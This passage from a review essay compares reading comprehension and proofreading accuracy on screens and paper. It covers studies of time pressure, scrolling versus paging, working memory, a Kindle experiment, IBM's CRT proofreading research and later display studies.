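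Despite the title, 84 of the 124 comparisons involved reading on paper, and many of the distractions were television or music, which each had an effect of −0.82. Instant messages, which are closer to the distractions on a work computer, had an effect of −0.30. The results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular distraction. The variance Shen reports implies a prediction interval from about −2.9 to 1.6.

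### Removing the gap with practice or keywords

If people read superficially on screen out of habit, a task that makes them read more deeply should help. Lauterman and Ackerman tested two such methods with 80 engineering students, who again had seven minutes per text. The first method was practice, in which half of the students took a test immediately after each of six texts and so could learn what the questions required. On the first two texts, students reading on screen scored lower and were more overconfident. By the last two, the gap had disappeared because only the on-screen scores had risen. The students reading on screen did not raise their predicted scores, so they seem not to have noticed their improvement.

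The other students read two texts in a row. For each text in turn, they then wrote four keywords, predicted their score and took the test. They showed no gap between screen and paper, even on their first two texts. The gap disappeared because their scores on paper were lower than those of the group that took the test immediately, although this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Their scores on screen were no higher than that group's.

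Lauterman and Ackerman argue that the delay made the test harder for everyone, and that writing keywords made up for this only on screen, where students had not already been reading deeply. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. A group with the same delay but no keywords would have tested it, but the experiment did not include one.

Lauterman and Ackerman (2014), in *Overcoming screen inferiority in learning and calibration*, found that practice removed the gap between screen and paper only among students who preferred reading on screen. Using keywords removed it for everyone at first, but after several texts it returned among students who preferred paper. Someone who checks documents on screen every day has far more practice than these students but may seldom find out what they missed, whereas the students in the practice group took a test after every text.

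### Tablets and younger readers

The effect of time pressure seems less consistent on handheld devices than on desktop computers. In *Tablets for all?*, Salmerón, Delgado and colleagues (2021) tested primary school pupils on paper and on tablets. Under time pressure, only the weaker readers did worse on a tablet than on paper. In *Cognitive effort in text processing and reading comprehension in print and on tablet*, an eye-tracking study from 2022, Delgado and Salmerón found that a time limit did not change how the tablet compared with paper. This agrees with the meta-analysis of handheld devices, where the gap was about the same with and without a limit.

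Posture could explain why tablets differ. In their earlier experiment, Delgado and Salmerón noted that a fixed monitor forces people into a position that might itself make it harder to concentrate, and they suggested repeating the experiment with tablets. The tablet results fit that idea, but they would also fit a weaker effect of time pressure than the first experiments suggested. In the 2020 experiment, the interaction between medium and time limit explained about 4% of the variance in comprehension that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 7% in Ackerman and Lauterman's experiment, and effects of this size are easy to miss.

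A known time limit probably widens the gap between screen and paper for undergraduates reading demanding texts on a desktop computer, since two research groups found this with different texts. Removing the limit does not reliably close the gap, as the humanities students in 2011 and the German children tested by Tüchler and Cain did worse on screen even with all the time they wanted.

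## Scrolling and long texts

Readers move through a long text on a screen by scrolling, which slides the text continuously, or by paging, which replaces one fixed screenful with the next. When Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled studies in which people had to scroll, comprehension was higher on paper than on the various digital devices by 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations. In studies without scrolling, the advantage for paper was only 0.03 to 0.12, and none of these smaller differences was reliable.

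Texts that need scrolling also tend to be longer, so either scrolling or length could cause the larger gap. If scrolling is the cause, people could avoid most of the gap without printing, by reading page by page on the screen.

### Comparing devices through a network

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger compared paper, computers, tablets, e-readers and smartphones, using 79 effect sizes from their 56 studies. In an ordinary meta-analysis, researchers can compare two devices only if someone has tested them against each other. In a network meta-analysis, they can also estimate comparisons that nobody has made directly. Suppose that some studies put tablets 0.10 behind paper and other studies put smartphones 0.40 behind paper. Tablets should then be ahead of smartphones by

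(tablet − paper) − (smartphone − paper) = −0.10 − (−0.40) = 0.30

The indirect estimate is less certain than either of the two estimates behind it. If those have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.15, the indirect one has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.15²), or about 0.16. If direct comparisons also exist, the analyst combines both kinds and gives more weight to the more precise one.

This calculation works only if the studies are alike in everything that matters except the device. If researchers gave smartphone readers harder texts than tablet readers, the difficulty of the text would show up as an effect of the smartphone. The data are also thin for some purposes. Five formats make ten possible pairs, so there are about eight effect sizes per pair on average, and fewer once the studies are split by scrolling. Paper ranked first, followed by tablets, e-readers, computers and smartphones, but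 the order of the four devices is probably less certain than paper's lead over them.

Comparing texts with and without scrolling has a similar weakness. A text needs no scrolling if it fits on one screen or if the experimenter has divided it into pages. Texts that fit on one screen are short, so their length could explain a small gap between screen and paper. Delgado and colleagues also found a larger gap in studies with scrolling, but the difference was smaller and not significant.

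The display alone may matter little when everything fits on one page. In *Paper vs. screen*, Nibaudeau and Poirel asked 68 people to name letters in a grid, either on a printed sheet or on a laptop. The two groups were about equally fast. On both paper and screen, the angle of the surface had some effect on which letters distracted people. Naming letters is very different from reading an article, though, and each condition had only about 17 people.

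### The same text scrolled and paged

A better test gives people the same text on the same kind of screen and varies only how they move through it. Piolat, Roussey and Thunin (1997) did this in *Effects of screen presentation on text reading and revising*, which also connects scrolling with error correction. In one experiment, French psychology students read a 574-word article, either using a scroll bar or clicking on page numbers. Those who clicked on page numbers were better at locating information in the text. Their written summaries scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

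In the other experiment, people who paged through texts while revising them made more global corrections than those who scrolled. Global corrections concern how the parts of a text fit together rather than a single word or phrase. They are the hardest corrections to make, and they are similar to resolving a contradiction between two passages.

The number of corrections is not a detection rate, because a person may notice a problem without knowing how to fix it. It also does not measure false alarms. Both groups worked on a screen, so the experiment compared layouts, not screen and paper.

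Scrolling was also clumsier in the 1990s. Brady, Cho and colleagues, in *Is Scrolling Disrupting While Reading?*, cite another study from 1997 in which ten computer scientists complained about having to click on a small scroll bar. The display also refreshed too slowly to show them where they were. The disadvantage of scrolling may be smaller with a modern mouse wheel or touchscreen.

Later experiments mostly found small differences or none. Wästlund and colleagues (2008) had Swedish students read one 1,000-word text by scrolling and another by paging, and comprehension was equal in both experiments. The students reacted more slowly to pop-ups while scrolling, which suggests that scrolling took up some attention. However, each comprehension test had only four to six questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In a 2011 experiment with Japanese office workers reading on smartphones,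 paging was slightly but not significantly better. Polish adults in another experiment that year remembered the same amount either way but took longer when they scrolled.

These tests mainly covered facts, and layout may matter more when readers have to connect ideas from different parts of a text. In Norway, 145 university students read a 1,492-word text on the physiology of sexuality on a smartphone or tablet. Some scrolled through one continuous document, and others paged through seven pages. Afterwards, without looking back at the text, they explained how men's and women's sexual responses are alike and different. The text never compared the two directly, so the students had to combine information from several paragraphs.

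Students who paged scored 9.1 points out of 22 on average, and those who scrolled scored 7.9. The difference is about 0.31 standard deviations, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). Screen size made no significant difference. Students using tablets enjoyed the text more when they scrolled, so people may prefer the layout that helps them less.

Brady and colleagues measured how much people scrolled. They recorded the screens of 381 American pupils in grades 5 to 8, who each read one part of a passage on a laptop and the other on paper, then took a test with the text available. A program compared images of the screen taken every tenth of a second and counted a scroll whenever the text had moved.

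For most pupils, the amount of scrolling was unrelated to their score. But among the 39% who had no preference between paper and screen, those who scrolled down more did worse. Brady and colleagues suggest that pupils with a preference had more experience of both media and had learned to cope with scrolling. This explanation is speculative, since the pattern appeared in only one of three groups. Pupils may also scroll more because they are already lost, so poor comprehension could cause the scrolling rather than result from it.

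### Working memory

The strongest evidence against scrolling comes from *To Scroll or Not To Scroll* (Sanchez and Wiley, 2009). Sanchez and Wiley measured students' working memory capacity, the ability to hold some information in mind while processing other information, by having them judge whether simple equations were correct and memorise a letter after each one.

In the first experiment, 40 American students had 15 minutes to read an illustrated text of about 2,700 words on the causes of ice ages. Half scrolled through a single web page. The others read the same text as 13 pages, one per section, and moved between them with "Next" and "Back" links. The text then disappeared and the students wrote an essay on what causes ice ages. Two people scored each essay for five causes the text had explained.

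Students who scrolled mentioned 1.4 of the five causes on average, and those who paged mentioned 2.5. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, far larger than the average effects in the meta-analyses. But with only 20 students in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations. The two groups wrote essays of similar length, so the students who paged did not score higher simply by writing more.

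The second experiment used the same design with 37 other students and a text of about 3,500 words on the Irish potato famine. Students who scrolled mentioned 3.3 of eight concepts and those who paged mentioned 3.6, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations that was not significant. The second experiment therefore did not replicate the large overall effect of the first.

The pattern for working memory did repeat. In both experiments, students with lower capacity wrote worse essays than those with higher capacity if they scrolled, but capacity made no significant difference among students who paged. Scrolling seems to harm mainly people who find it hard to keep several things in mind at once. In the second experiment, the students with the highest capacity even appeared to do slightly better when they scrolled.

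Paging had an additional advantage in these experiments because each page contained exactly one section, so a page break marked the end of a topic. Piolat and colleagues had used pages of equal length, which could split a section, and Sanchez and Wiley suggest that this may have reduced the benefit of paging. A PDF also breaks wherever a page is full, so its readers may gain less from paging than the students in the first experiment did.

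The students were also new to the subject, because Sanchez and Wiley excluded people who already knew much about it, including 12 from the second experiment. A specialist checking a report in their own field has less to hold in mind and may suffer less from scrolling, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

### The account by place on the page

The usual explanation for an advantage of paging is that each passage has a fixed place on a page. A reader may remember that a figure was near the top of a left-hand page, just before a table, which helps them find it again and compare it with a later one. When the text scrolls, the figure can appear anywhere on the screen, so its position is no longer a useful clue. Readers may then spend effort keeping track of where things are and have less left for the meaning.

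People remember where they read things. Brady and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which people who remembered a passage better also tended to remember which page it was on. In a 1994 French study, people could point to where each word of a sentence had been on the screen. In a 2007 eye-tracking study, readers asked to look back at a word found it immediately, without rereading the passage.

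None of these results shows that memory for place improves comprehension, because someone who pays close attention to a passage may remember both its content and its position. Finding a word a few lines back is also much easier than finding one 20 pages back.

The Norwegian experiment gives more direct evidence, because the researchers recorded how often students returned to an earlier page and stopped there for at least two seconds. Students who paged went back 3.5 times on average, compared with 2.5 for those who scrolled. The account predicts this difference, since readers should be more willing to look back if they know where to look.

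Students who scrolled went back further each time, an average of 2.9 pages compared with 2.1 for those who paged. They may have had trouble finding the passage, or scrolling may make it easy to go a long way. They did not seem to overshoot and then correct themselves. Students who went back more often did not understand the text significantly better (r = 0.15, p = 0.076), and the distance they went back was unrelated to understanding. Paging changed how students moved through the text, but there is little evidence that this is why those who paged understood it better.

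Two other explanations fit the results of Sanchez and Wiley about equally well. People with low working memory capacity may find it harder to control their attention while the text moves, or they may need page breaks to remind them to stop and work out how the last section fits with the rest. Neither explanation depends on readers remembering where a passage was. Sanchez and Wiley note that choosing between them would require detailed records of how people read.

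Some readers also compensate for the lack of fixed positions. Brady and colleagues suggest that people may remember a passage by its distance from a heading or picture, which stays the same when the text scrolls. They also cite a study of 15 German students, most of whom preferred to keep their eyes on a small part of the screen and scroll the text into it. For these readers, a passage's position on the screen carries almost no information, but they may not need it.

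Dillon and colleagues (1990) found that showing a 3,500-word article 60 lines at a time instead of 20 had no effect on comprehension. The larger window should have improved comprehension if keeping more text in view helped readers form a map of it. The evidence on much smaller screens is mixed. In a 2010 experiment with texts of about 500 words, American students remembered less from a phone-sized display than from a full one, and less still when larger type forced them to scroll more. A later comparison of 276 people reading on phones and computers found slightly higher scores on phones.

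### Whether longer texts widen the gap

Singer and Alexander (2017) argued in a review that paper has an advantage mainly for texts of 500 words or more. According to Brady and colleagues, the review covered 15 studies that compared paper and digital reading. In six of the seven studies with longer texts, people understood more on paper. The exception involved second-language readers, who liked being able to look words up on the device. In the eight studies with shorter texts, there was either no difference or an advantage for digital reading.

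If text length did not affect the outcome, the chance that all six results favouring paper would come from the seven studies with longer texts would be 7 in 5,005, or about 0.14%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless Singer and Alexander chose the 500-word boundary after seeing the results. But this calculation does not account for the size of each difference, and the studies may have differed in ways other than length.

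In the meta-analysis by Delgado and colleagues, by contrast, the gap was about the same for texts above and below 1,000 words. Both findings can be true because texts of 500 to 1,000 words count as "long" in one analysis and "short" in the other. The gap could appear somewhere around 500 words and then stop growing.

A 500-word threshold would make sense if the difference depends on whether the text fits on one screen. Brady and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which students did equally well on both media when the passage fitted on one screen, but worse on the digital version when it did not. If this explanation is right, 500 words matters only because scrolling begins at roughly that length, and the threshold would change with screen and type size.

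The limited evidence on longer texts also gives no sign that the gap keeps growing. In Delgado and Salmerón's experiment, students with unlimited time understood a 3,010-word article equally well in print and on screen. In Sanchez and Wiley's two experiments, the difference between scrolling and paging was smaller with the longer text, although the topics and tests also differed. But all of these texts are much shorter than many reports, contracts or manuscripts.

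### A long story in print and on a Kindle

In *Comparing Comprehension of a Long Text Read in Print Book*, Mangen, Olivier and Velay (2019) had 50 young adults in France, with an average age of 24, read a mystery story by Elizabeth George. The story was about 10,800 words long and took about an hour to read. Half read it in a printed pocket book and half on a Kindle DX, a large e-reader. Only two of the 50 regularly read on such a device.

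Kindle readers in Mangen and colleagues' experiment pressed a button to turn the page instead of scrolling. The Kindle and paper versions came from the same PDF file, with the same 28 pages, type size and line breaks. The Kindle's screen reflects light as paper does. The researchers removed the page numbers from both versions and hid the Kindle's progress bar because they wanted to know whether handling a book helps readers keep track of where they are in the text.

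Afterwards, the readers judged from memory whether words and sentences had appeared in the story, answered questions about its characters, places, objects and timing, and sorted 14 events into order. Mangen and colleagues scored the sorting task by counting how many of the 91 possible pairs of events a reader had put in the wrong order.

| Measure | Print | Kindle | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
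| Reading time (minutes) | 59 | 57 | No |
| Correct judgments of words (of 90) | 59.8 | 61.2 | No |
| Correct judgments of sentences (of 40) | 27.5 | 26.5 | No |
| Correct answers, all factual questions | 63.5% | 60.5% | No |
| Correct answers, questions on time and order | 57.1% | 44.0% | Yes |
| Pairs of events in the wrong order (of 91) | 4.8 | 7.8 | Yes |

The readers also had to say whether each of 16 events came from the first, second or last third of the story. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly. Readers of the printed book did better on events from the first third, but this is weak evidence because the effect of the medium did not vary significantly between the three parts.

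The evidence for differences in timing and plot order is not much stronger. Both have p-values just below 0.05, and the experiment included about ten comparisons. There were only seven timing questions, so the gap of 13 percentage points is less than one question. However, Mangen and colleagues had predicted difficulties with place and time, and both significant differences concerned time or order.

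The groups may still have differed in general comprehension, even though the other tests showed no difference. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a gap as small as the average in the meta-analyses. The text was also a story, and most of the meta-analyses found little or no gap for stories.

Mangen and colleagues attribute the results to touch. A reader holding a book can feel how many pages lie on each side, and turning them adds to the sense of progress, whereas a Kindle feels the same on the first page as on the last. Events in this story happened in almost the same order as they appeared in the text, so remembering where something was would also help readers remember when it happened. People who were better at locating events also ordered them more accurately, with a correlation of about 0.36 in magnitude.

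The design of the book makes the explanation less convincing. The story filled 28 pages of an otherwise blank 250-page volume that was 1.8 centimetres thick, so only about two millimetres of paper moved from one side to the other during the whole story. Readers may have noticed this change, but it is slight. An open book also shows two facing pages where the Kindle shows one, so readers can also remember whether a passage was on the left or the right. The advantage in remembering order could come from that as much as from the feel of the pages.

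The result also complicates the explanation that readers remember text by its place on the page. Each sentence had a fixed place on the Kindle's pages. If that were all readers needed, the two groups should have remembered the order of events equally well. Either something else about a book helps, or the difference was due to chance.

Most e-readers show page numbers or a progress bar, so ordinary readers have more help than these participants did. Mangen and colleagues do not know whether such visual cues work as well as physical ones, and recommend testing this. In an earlier experiment by Mangen and Kuiken, people who read a story of about 2,700 words on paper felt they had a better grasp of its length and their place in it than people who read it on an iPad, but the paper readers did no better on the tests.

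### Contradictions between distant passages

To catch a contradiction between distant passages, a reader has to remember enough of the earlier one to sense that something is wrong, then find it again and compare the two.

The evidence mostly suggests that reading on screens with fixed pages doesn't impair memory of earlier passages. Mangen's Kindle readers recognised sentences and recalled facts about as well as the print readers, though the sample was small. They were less accurate about when events happened. A contradiction about sequence, such as a report that describes a committee approving a plan before anyone had written it, might therefore be easier to miss on a screen than a contradiction about a name or a place.

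Finding the earlier passage should be easier with fixed pages, on paper or on a screen. But the readers in these experiments rarely went back. Among the pupils whom Brady and colleagues recorded, 37% never scrolled up, even after the experimenter had shown them how. The Norwegian students went back about three times in a text of nearly 1,500 words, although they knew they would have to write about it from memory. People who are looking for errors probably go back more often, so fixed pages could help them more than they help people reading to learn.

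Screens also have a search function, which Mangen and colleagues switched off. Search can find every mention of a name or number in seconds, which nobody can do on paper. It is less useful when the conflicting passages use different words, and it helps only a reader who already suspects a conflict.

Only one of these experiments, the revision task by Piolat and colleagues, involved improving a faulty text. Participants made more global corrections when they paged than when they scrolled. Given this result and the comprehension studies, scrolling probably makes people somewhat less likely to detect errors that span several screens. There is much less reason to expect an effect on errors within a single sentence. If scrolling is the main problem, showing a document in fixed pages on the screen should provide some of the benefit people hope to get from printing it.

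## Proofreading on the screens of the 1980s and 1990s

The earliest experiments comparing how well people find errors on screen and on paper date from the 1980s, when computer terminals were arriving in ordinary offices. The largest set comes from IBM, where John Gould led a programme to find out why people read more slowly on a terminal than on paper. Gould's team mostly had people proofread, so the experiments also measured the share of errors they found.

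The displays were cathode-ray tubes (CRTs), glass tubes in which a beam draws the image on a glowing coating. The IBM 3277, the terminal used in most of the early experiments, showed green letters on a dark background. Each letter was a pattern of dots in a grid seven wide and nine high.

### A day of proofreading at a terminal

In *Doing the same work with hard copy and with … computer terminals*, Gould and Grischkowsky (1984) had 24 clerk-typists read articles for misspellings for 45 minutes in each of six work periods in a day. The articles contained about one misspelling per 150 words. The typists circled errors on paper and pointed to them on screen.

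According to Vitello, whose tables supply most of the figures from these decades, the typists read about 205 words a minute on paper and 159 on screen, which is 22% slower. They missed 30% of the misspellings on paper and 33% on screen, a difference that was not significant and did not grow significantly over the day. Gould and Grischkowsky found no difference in comfort or vision.

At these speeds, a typist would come across nearly 300 misspellings in a day on screen and about 370 on paper. The texts in the later IBM experiments each contained only about 6 to 15, so the 1984 detection rates are probably the most precise of the programme.

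### The search for a single cause

In *Reading is slower from CRT displays than from paper* (1987), Gould's team changed one feature at a time to see whether the difference in speed would disappear. Often they made the paper more like the screen. To test whether people read slowly on a terminal because it stands upright, they stood the paper in a copy holder. People read it at 216 words a minute, the same speed as when it lay flat on a table, compared with 185 on screen. Turning the page sideways to give it the proportions of a screen made no difference, and neither did reversing its polarity by printing light letters on a dark background.

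The team then had nine people proofread from ordinary print, the screen and colour photographs of the screen. A photograph shows the same letter shapes as the screen, but it does not flicker or give off light, and the reader can move it.

| | Print | Photograph of the screen | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words read per minute | 222 | 176 | 165 |
| Misspellings found | 85% | 82% | 69% |

The screen slowed people down by 57 words a minute and the photograph by 46, so the appearance of the letters seems to explain about 80% of the loss of speed. Detection fell by 16 percentage points with the screen but by only 3 with the photograph. If the drop in detection was real, its main cause must be something a photograph lacks, such as flicker or a fixed position.

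The difference in the number of errors found may not have been real. The team used the same model of terminal in several experiments, and this is the only one in which people found significantly fewer errors on it.

| What the experimenters varied | Readers | Found on paper | Found on the IBM 3277 | Slower on screen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day (the 1984 experiment) | 24 | 70% | 67% | 22% |
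| Paper flat or upright | 12 | 61% and 67% | 65% | 14% |
| Paper normal or sideways | 9 | 76% and 76% | 75% | 11–13% |
| Print or photograph | 9 | 85% (print) | 69% | 26% |
| Model of screen | 10 | 84% | 85% | 17% |
| Polarity and shape of the paper | 10 | 76–79% | 90% | 3–8% |

Readers were slower on the terminal in every experiment, although the difference in the last one was not significant. Their detection rates were not consistently lower on the terminal. When the experiments are weighted by number of readers, the average detection rate was only about one percentage point lower on the terminal than on paper.

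### Sharper letters

*Reading from CRT displays can be as fast as reading from paper* (1987) describes a search for a display on which people would read as fast as on paper. Newer monitors made it possible to use the same font, polarity, size and layout on both media. With an ordinary colour monitor, people read 209 words a minute on screen and 220 on paper. With sharper monitors of 1,024 by 1,024 dots, the gap fell to between two and five words a minute and was no longer significant. Polarity affected reading speed on these screens but not on paper. In one comparison, people read 254 words a minute with dark letters on a light background and 236 with the reverse.

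Letters made of dots have jagged edges. Anti-aliasing adds grey dots along the edges to make them look smooth. Fifteen people found 65% of the misspellings with jagged letters, 73% with smoothed letters and 77% on paper, reading at 240, 252 and 262 words a minute respectively. Only the difference in speed between jagged letters and paper was significant. Each text contained six to nine misspellings, so the 12-point gap between jagged letters and paper amounts to about one misspelling per reader.

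In the last experiment, the team also tested very poor print with distorted letters. Eighteen people found 42% of the misspellings on it, compared with 69% on good print. On three screens they found between 63% and 72%, significantly more than on the poor print. Badly formed letters can make people miss errors in any medium, but the letters in the poor print were much worse than those on any of the screens.

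Gould, Alfaro and colleagues (1987), in *Why reading was slower from CRT displays than from paper*, concluded from 15 experiments that the difference was mainly due to image quality. People read as fast on screen as on paper when the display had print-like fonts, dark letters on a light background, smoothed edges and relatively high resolution. Each feature probably helped, but the team could not say how much. They ruled out three other explanations: an inherent defect in CRTs, the reader's age and the reader's experience with screens.

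Jorna's *Image Quality Determines Differences in Reading Performance and Perceived Image Quality* also supports this conclusion about speed. Better image quality made people read faster from both CRTs and photographs, and by a similar amount.

Image quality is a less convincing explanation for missed errors than for slow reading. The photographs had reproduced the slow reading but not the drop in detection, and the team did not know what visual mechanism slowed reading. Reviewers also became more cautious. Dillon, McKnight and Richardson (1988), in *Reading from paper versus reading from screens*, listed lower accuracy among five reported disadvantages of screens and presented the IBM evidence that image quality was the crucial factor. Four years later, Dillon (1992), in *Reading from paper versus screens*, concluded that no single variable explained the differences between the media.

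### Experiments with lower detection on screen

Other researchers did find that people missed more errors on screen. Wright and Lickorish (1983), in *Proof-reading texts on screen and paper*, used articles of about 1,500 words with 39 errors each. An Apple II computer displayed the text in white letters on black. Some people noted the errors on the screen, and others noted them on a separate sheet of paper.

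Participants who used a separate sheet missed 8.1 errors on screen and 7.2 in the paper condition, a significant difference. Those who made their notes on the screen missed 7.5 and 6.8, which was not a significant difference. The two gaps are almost the same size, so there is only weak evidence that the way of marking errors changed the effect of the medium on accuracy.

The method of marking had a clearer effect on speed. People who marked errors on the screen took five minutes longer than on paper for their first text, but only 2.9 minutes longer for their second. For people who marked errors on a separate sheet, the delay stayed at about three minutes. Some of the initial delay probably came from learning to mark errors on a computer.

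Creed, Dennis and Newstead (1987), in *Proof-reading on VDUs*, compared three kinds of error: a letter replaced with one that looked similar, as "c" and "e" do, a letter replaced with one that looked different, and errors of syntax. Each text contained 18 errors, presumably six of each kind. The table gives the average number of errors that people found, with the two column layouts of the second experiment averaged together.

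| Kind of error | Print, first experiment | Photograph, first experiment | Screen, first experiment | Paper, second experiment | Screen, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking letter | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Different-looking letter | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Syntax | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Overall, people found significantly fewer errors on screen than on paper in both experiments. For similar-looking letters, the photograph in the first experiment was nearly as bad as the screen, which suggests that people could not see the difference between the letters. This is the opposite of the IBM result with photographs. Both results could be true if image quality affects detection mainly when the error is a small visual detail. But error type significantly affected the gap between screen and paper only in the second experiment, where the gap was largest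 for syntax errors, which fuzzy letters do not explain well.

People in these experiments marked errors with a pen on paper and with a joystick on screen. The joystick doesn't seem to have discouraged them from marking errors in general, because they marked almost as many of the wrong letters that looked different from the correct ones on screen as on paper. However, they may have used the joystick only for errors they were sure of.

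### Longer sessions and later displays

In *Proof-reading*, Wilkinson and Robinshaw (1987) had 24 people proofread for 50 minutes without a break, either on paper or on a screen with light green letters on a darker green background. The errors were misspellings, wrong capitals and missing or extra spaces. The figures below are approximate because Vitello read them off graphs.

| Minutes | Missed on paper | Missed on screen | Lines read on paper | Lines read on screen |
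|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 22% | 25% | 145 | 110 |
| 11–20 | 25% | 33% | 150 | 115 |
| 21–30 | 25% | 30% | 150 | 115 |
| 31–40 | 22% | 30% | 150 | 115 |
| 41–50 | 25% | 38% | 150 | 125 |

The share of missed errors rose significantly more over the session on screen than on paper. Misses on screen jumped in the second ten minutes, stayed level and then jumped again at the end, when people also read faster. The last jump could come from hurrying to finish as much as from fatigue.

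Gould and Grischkowsky found no such decline in a full day of 45-minute sessions. The difference might come from the displays or the types of error. A missing space, for example, may be harder to see than a misspelling. No experiment from this period tested these explanations against each other.

Ziefle's *Effects of display resolution on visual performance* (1998) used screens much closer to modern ones, with dark letters on a light grey background. Twenty students found 78% of the misspellings on paper, 73% on a screen with 120 dots per inch and 70% on one with 60. They read 201 words a minute on paper, 182 on the 120-dot screen and 179 on the 60-dot screen. Both speed and accuracy were significantly worse on each screen than on paper.

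Doubling the resolution did not significantly change the gap between screen and paper in Ziefle's experiment. Harpster and Freivalds did find an effect of resolution on visual search in *VDT Screen Resolution and Operator Performance*, where people did worst on a low-resolution screen and best on print. Searching for particular shapes may depend more on sharpness than proofreading does, since a proofreader can also use the meaning of the sentence. Ziefle's result is the main problem for the image-quality explanation, because the display had most of the features that had removed the speed gap at IBM.

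### Speed and accuracy together

People can usually catch more errors by reading more slowly. If they find as many errors on screen as on paper but take longer, proofreading on screen is still less efficient. They might have matched their detection rate on paper only by slowing down.

In *Reading and skimming from computer screens and books*, Muter and Maurutto (1991) asked people to skim stories. People covered 851 words a minute in a book and 501 on a CRT, but those skimming on the CRT answered more comprehension questions correctly, 2.8 out of 10 compared with 2.1. Muter and Maurutto multiplied speed by the proportion of correct answers to get an effective rate, which was 180 words a minute for the book and 141 for the CRT. The difference was not significant.

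The same calculation makes the 1984 IBM result look worse for the screen. On paper, the typists read 205 words a minute and found 70% of the errors, an effective rate of about 143 words a minute. On screen, they read 159 words a minute and found 67%, an effective rate of about 107, which is 26% lower. In 45 minutes, a typist would find about 43 misspellings on paper and 32 on screen, even though the detection rates were close.

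Someone who must finish a document, however long it takes, should compare screen and paper by detection rate, while someone with more text than they can check in the time available should compare them by errors found per hour. In the experiments by Wright and Lickorish, Wilkinson and Robinshaw, and Ziefle, people were both slower and less accurate on screen, so a trade-off between speed and accuracy cannot explain the results.

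The detection rates from this period also leave out false alarms, which can vary with the typeface even on paper. In *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces*, people found errors about equally well in typewritten and typeset text but raised more false alarms in the typewritten version.

### Small samples and unfamiliar equipment

Most of the IBM experiments were too small to detect a modest difference in accuracy. Suppose that readers have a 75% chance of catching each error and read one text with eight errors on each medium. By chance alone, one reader's detection rate on one text varies with a standard deviation of

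√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The difference between two texts varies by 15 × √2, or about 22 points, and the average difference for 15 readers has a standard error of 22/√15, or nearly 6 points. The gap between screen and paper would then have to be about 12 points to reach significance. Detecting a true gap of five points, as Ziefle found with the sharper screen, would take about 150 readers for an 80% chance of success.

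The IBM results and Ziefle's therefore conflict less than they seem to. In the second IBM series, readers found an average of about one percentage point fewer errors on the best screen in each experiment than on paper. But even with all 94 readers combined, the margin of error is at least four or five points, so an average gap of five points would be near the limit of what is consistent with those results.

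Screens could also have looked worse because many of the people in the earliest experiments had little or no experience with computers. Oliver (1993), in *Proofreading on Paper and Screens*, compared novice computer users with people who had significant proofreading experience. The experienced group did better on screen, but the two groups did equally well on paper. Greater proofreading skill should have helped on paper too, so the difference probably came from being used to the screen.

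One experiment, however, gave no sign that beginners did worse. In *Analysis of errors located by business students in hardcopy versus softcopy documents*, Seibel (1988) had 61 high school students proofread a letter, a report and a memo on paper and on screen. They found the same number of errors in each medium, and students with no more than two years of computer experience found about one more error than the others. But since the students read the same three documents twice, their memory of the first reading may have hidden some effect of the medium.

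### Which results depend on old displays

Reading was slow on terminals like the IBM 3277 largely because they displayed letters in a way that no current screen does. By 1991, Muter and Maurutto found no significant difference in reading speed between books and ordinary computer monitors, even without smoothed letters. Their experiments had a better than 90% chance of detecting a 10% difference in the effective rate. However, their participants read stories for comprehension. Seven years later, when Ziefle had students look for misspellings, they were still about 10% slower on screen.

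Creed and colleagues' results for similar-looking letters probably also depended on the display. Hardly anyone now marks errors with a joystick, and green-on-green screens like Wilkinson and Robinshaw's have disappeared. But accuracy could decline over a long session for reasons other than poor contrast, such as sitting in a fixed position.

Some difficulties of working on screen had little to do with how the letters looked. In *A Comparison of Reading Paper and On-Line Documents*, O'Hara and Sellen (1997) watched ten colleagues, all daily computer users, summarise a four-page article, five on paper and five in Microsoft Word. Four of the five who worked on screen said they would naturally have annotated a paper copy, but only one tried to do so in Word. Some didn't want to alter the original text, and they found it hard to make marks that stood out from it. People with paper could keep a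 finger on one page while they looked at another, whereas people on screen complained of slow scrolling. Slow computers partly explain the scrolling problem, but not the habits of annotating and comparing pages. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether these habits help people find errors.

The larger gap for syntax errors in Creed and colleagues' second experiment may also have persisted on newer displays, since readers find such errors by relating words to each other. There is very little other evidence from this period on errors that depend on context. Vitello describes a small experiment by Gujar and colleagues (1998), in which ten people looked for words replaced by rhymes, such as "fake" for "cake", on two screens and four versions of paper. Neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly among the six conditions, but with ten readers only a large difference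 would have been significant.

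## Proofreading on modern screens

Liquid-crystal displays largely replaced cathode-ray tubes in the early 2000s. They don't flicker, they are sharper than most of the screens in the IBM experiments, and they normally show dark letters on a white background. People also have far more practice with screens now. If poor displays and unfamiliar equipment explained the missed errors of the 1980s, people should now find as many errors on screen as on paper.

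### Short stories on a laptop and a tablet

The largest test is a set of four proofreading experiments from Düsseldorf. Köpper described them in a doctoral thesis, *Lesen am Bildschirm* (2015), and Köpper, Mayr and Buchner published them as an article the following year. Nearly all the readers were students in their early twenties. In the first three experiments, readers had three minutes for each short story of about 870 words, which contained 16 misspellings and 14 grammar errors, such as wrong verb forms. In the fourth, they had two minutes for each story of about 540 words, which contained 20 errors.

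Readers called out each error they noticed and its line number. Each story filled one page with the same layout on both media, so nobody had to scroll. The laptop screen was tilted 75 degrees from the horizontal, and the paper lay on a stand at 15 degrees. The accuracy score was the number of errors found minus the number of false alarms.

Köpper compared one group that proofread on screen with another that proofread on paper. People who proofread on both may put more effort into whichever seems harder, which would hide a real difference.

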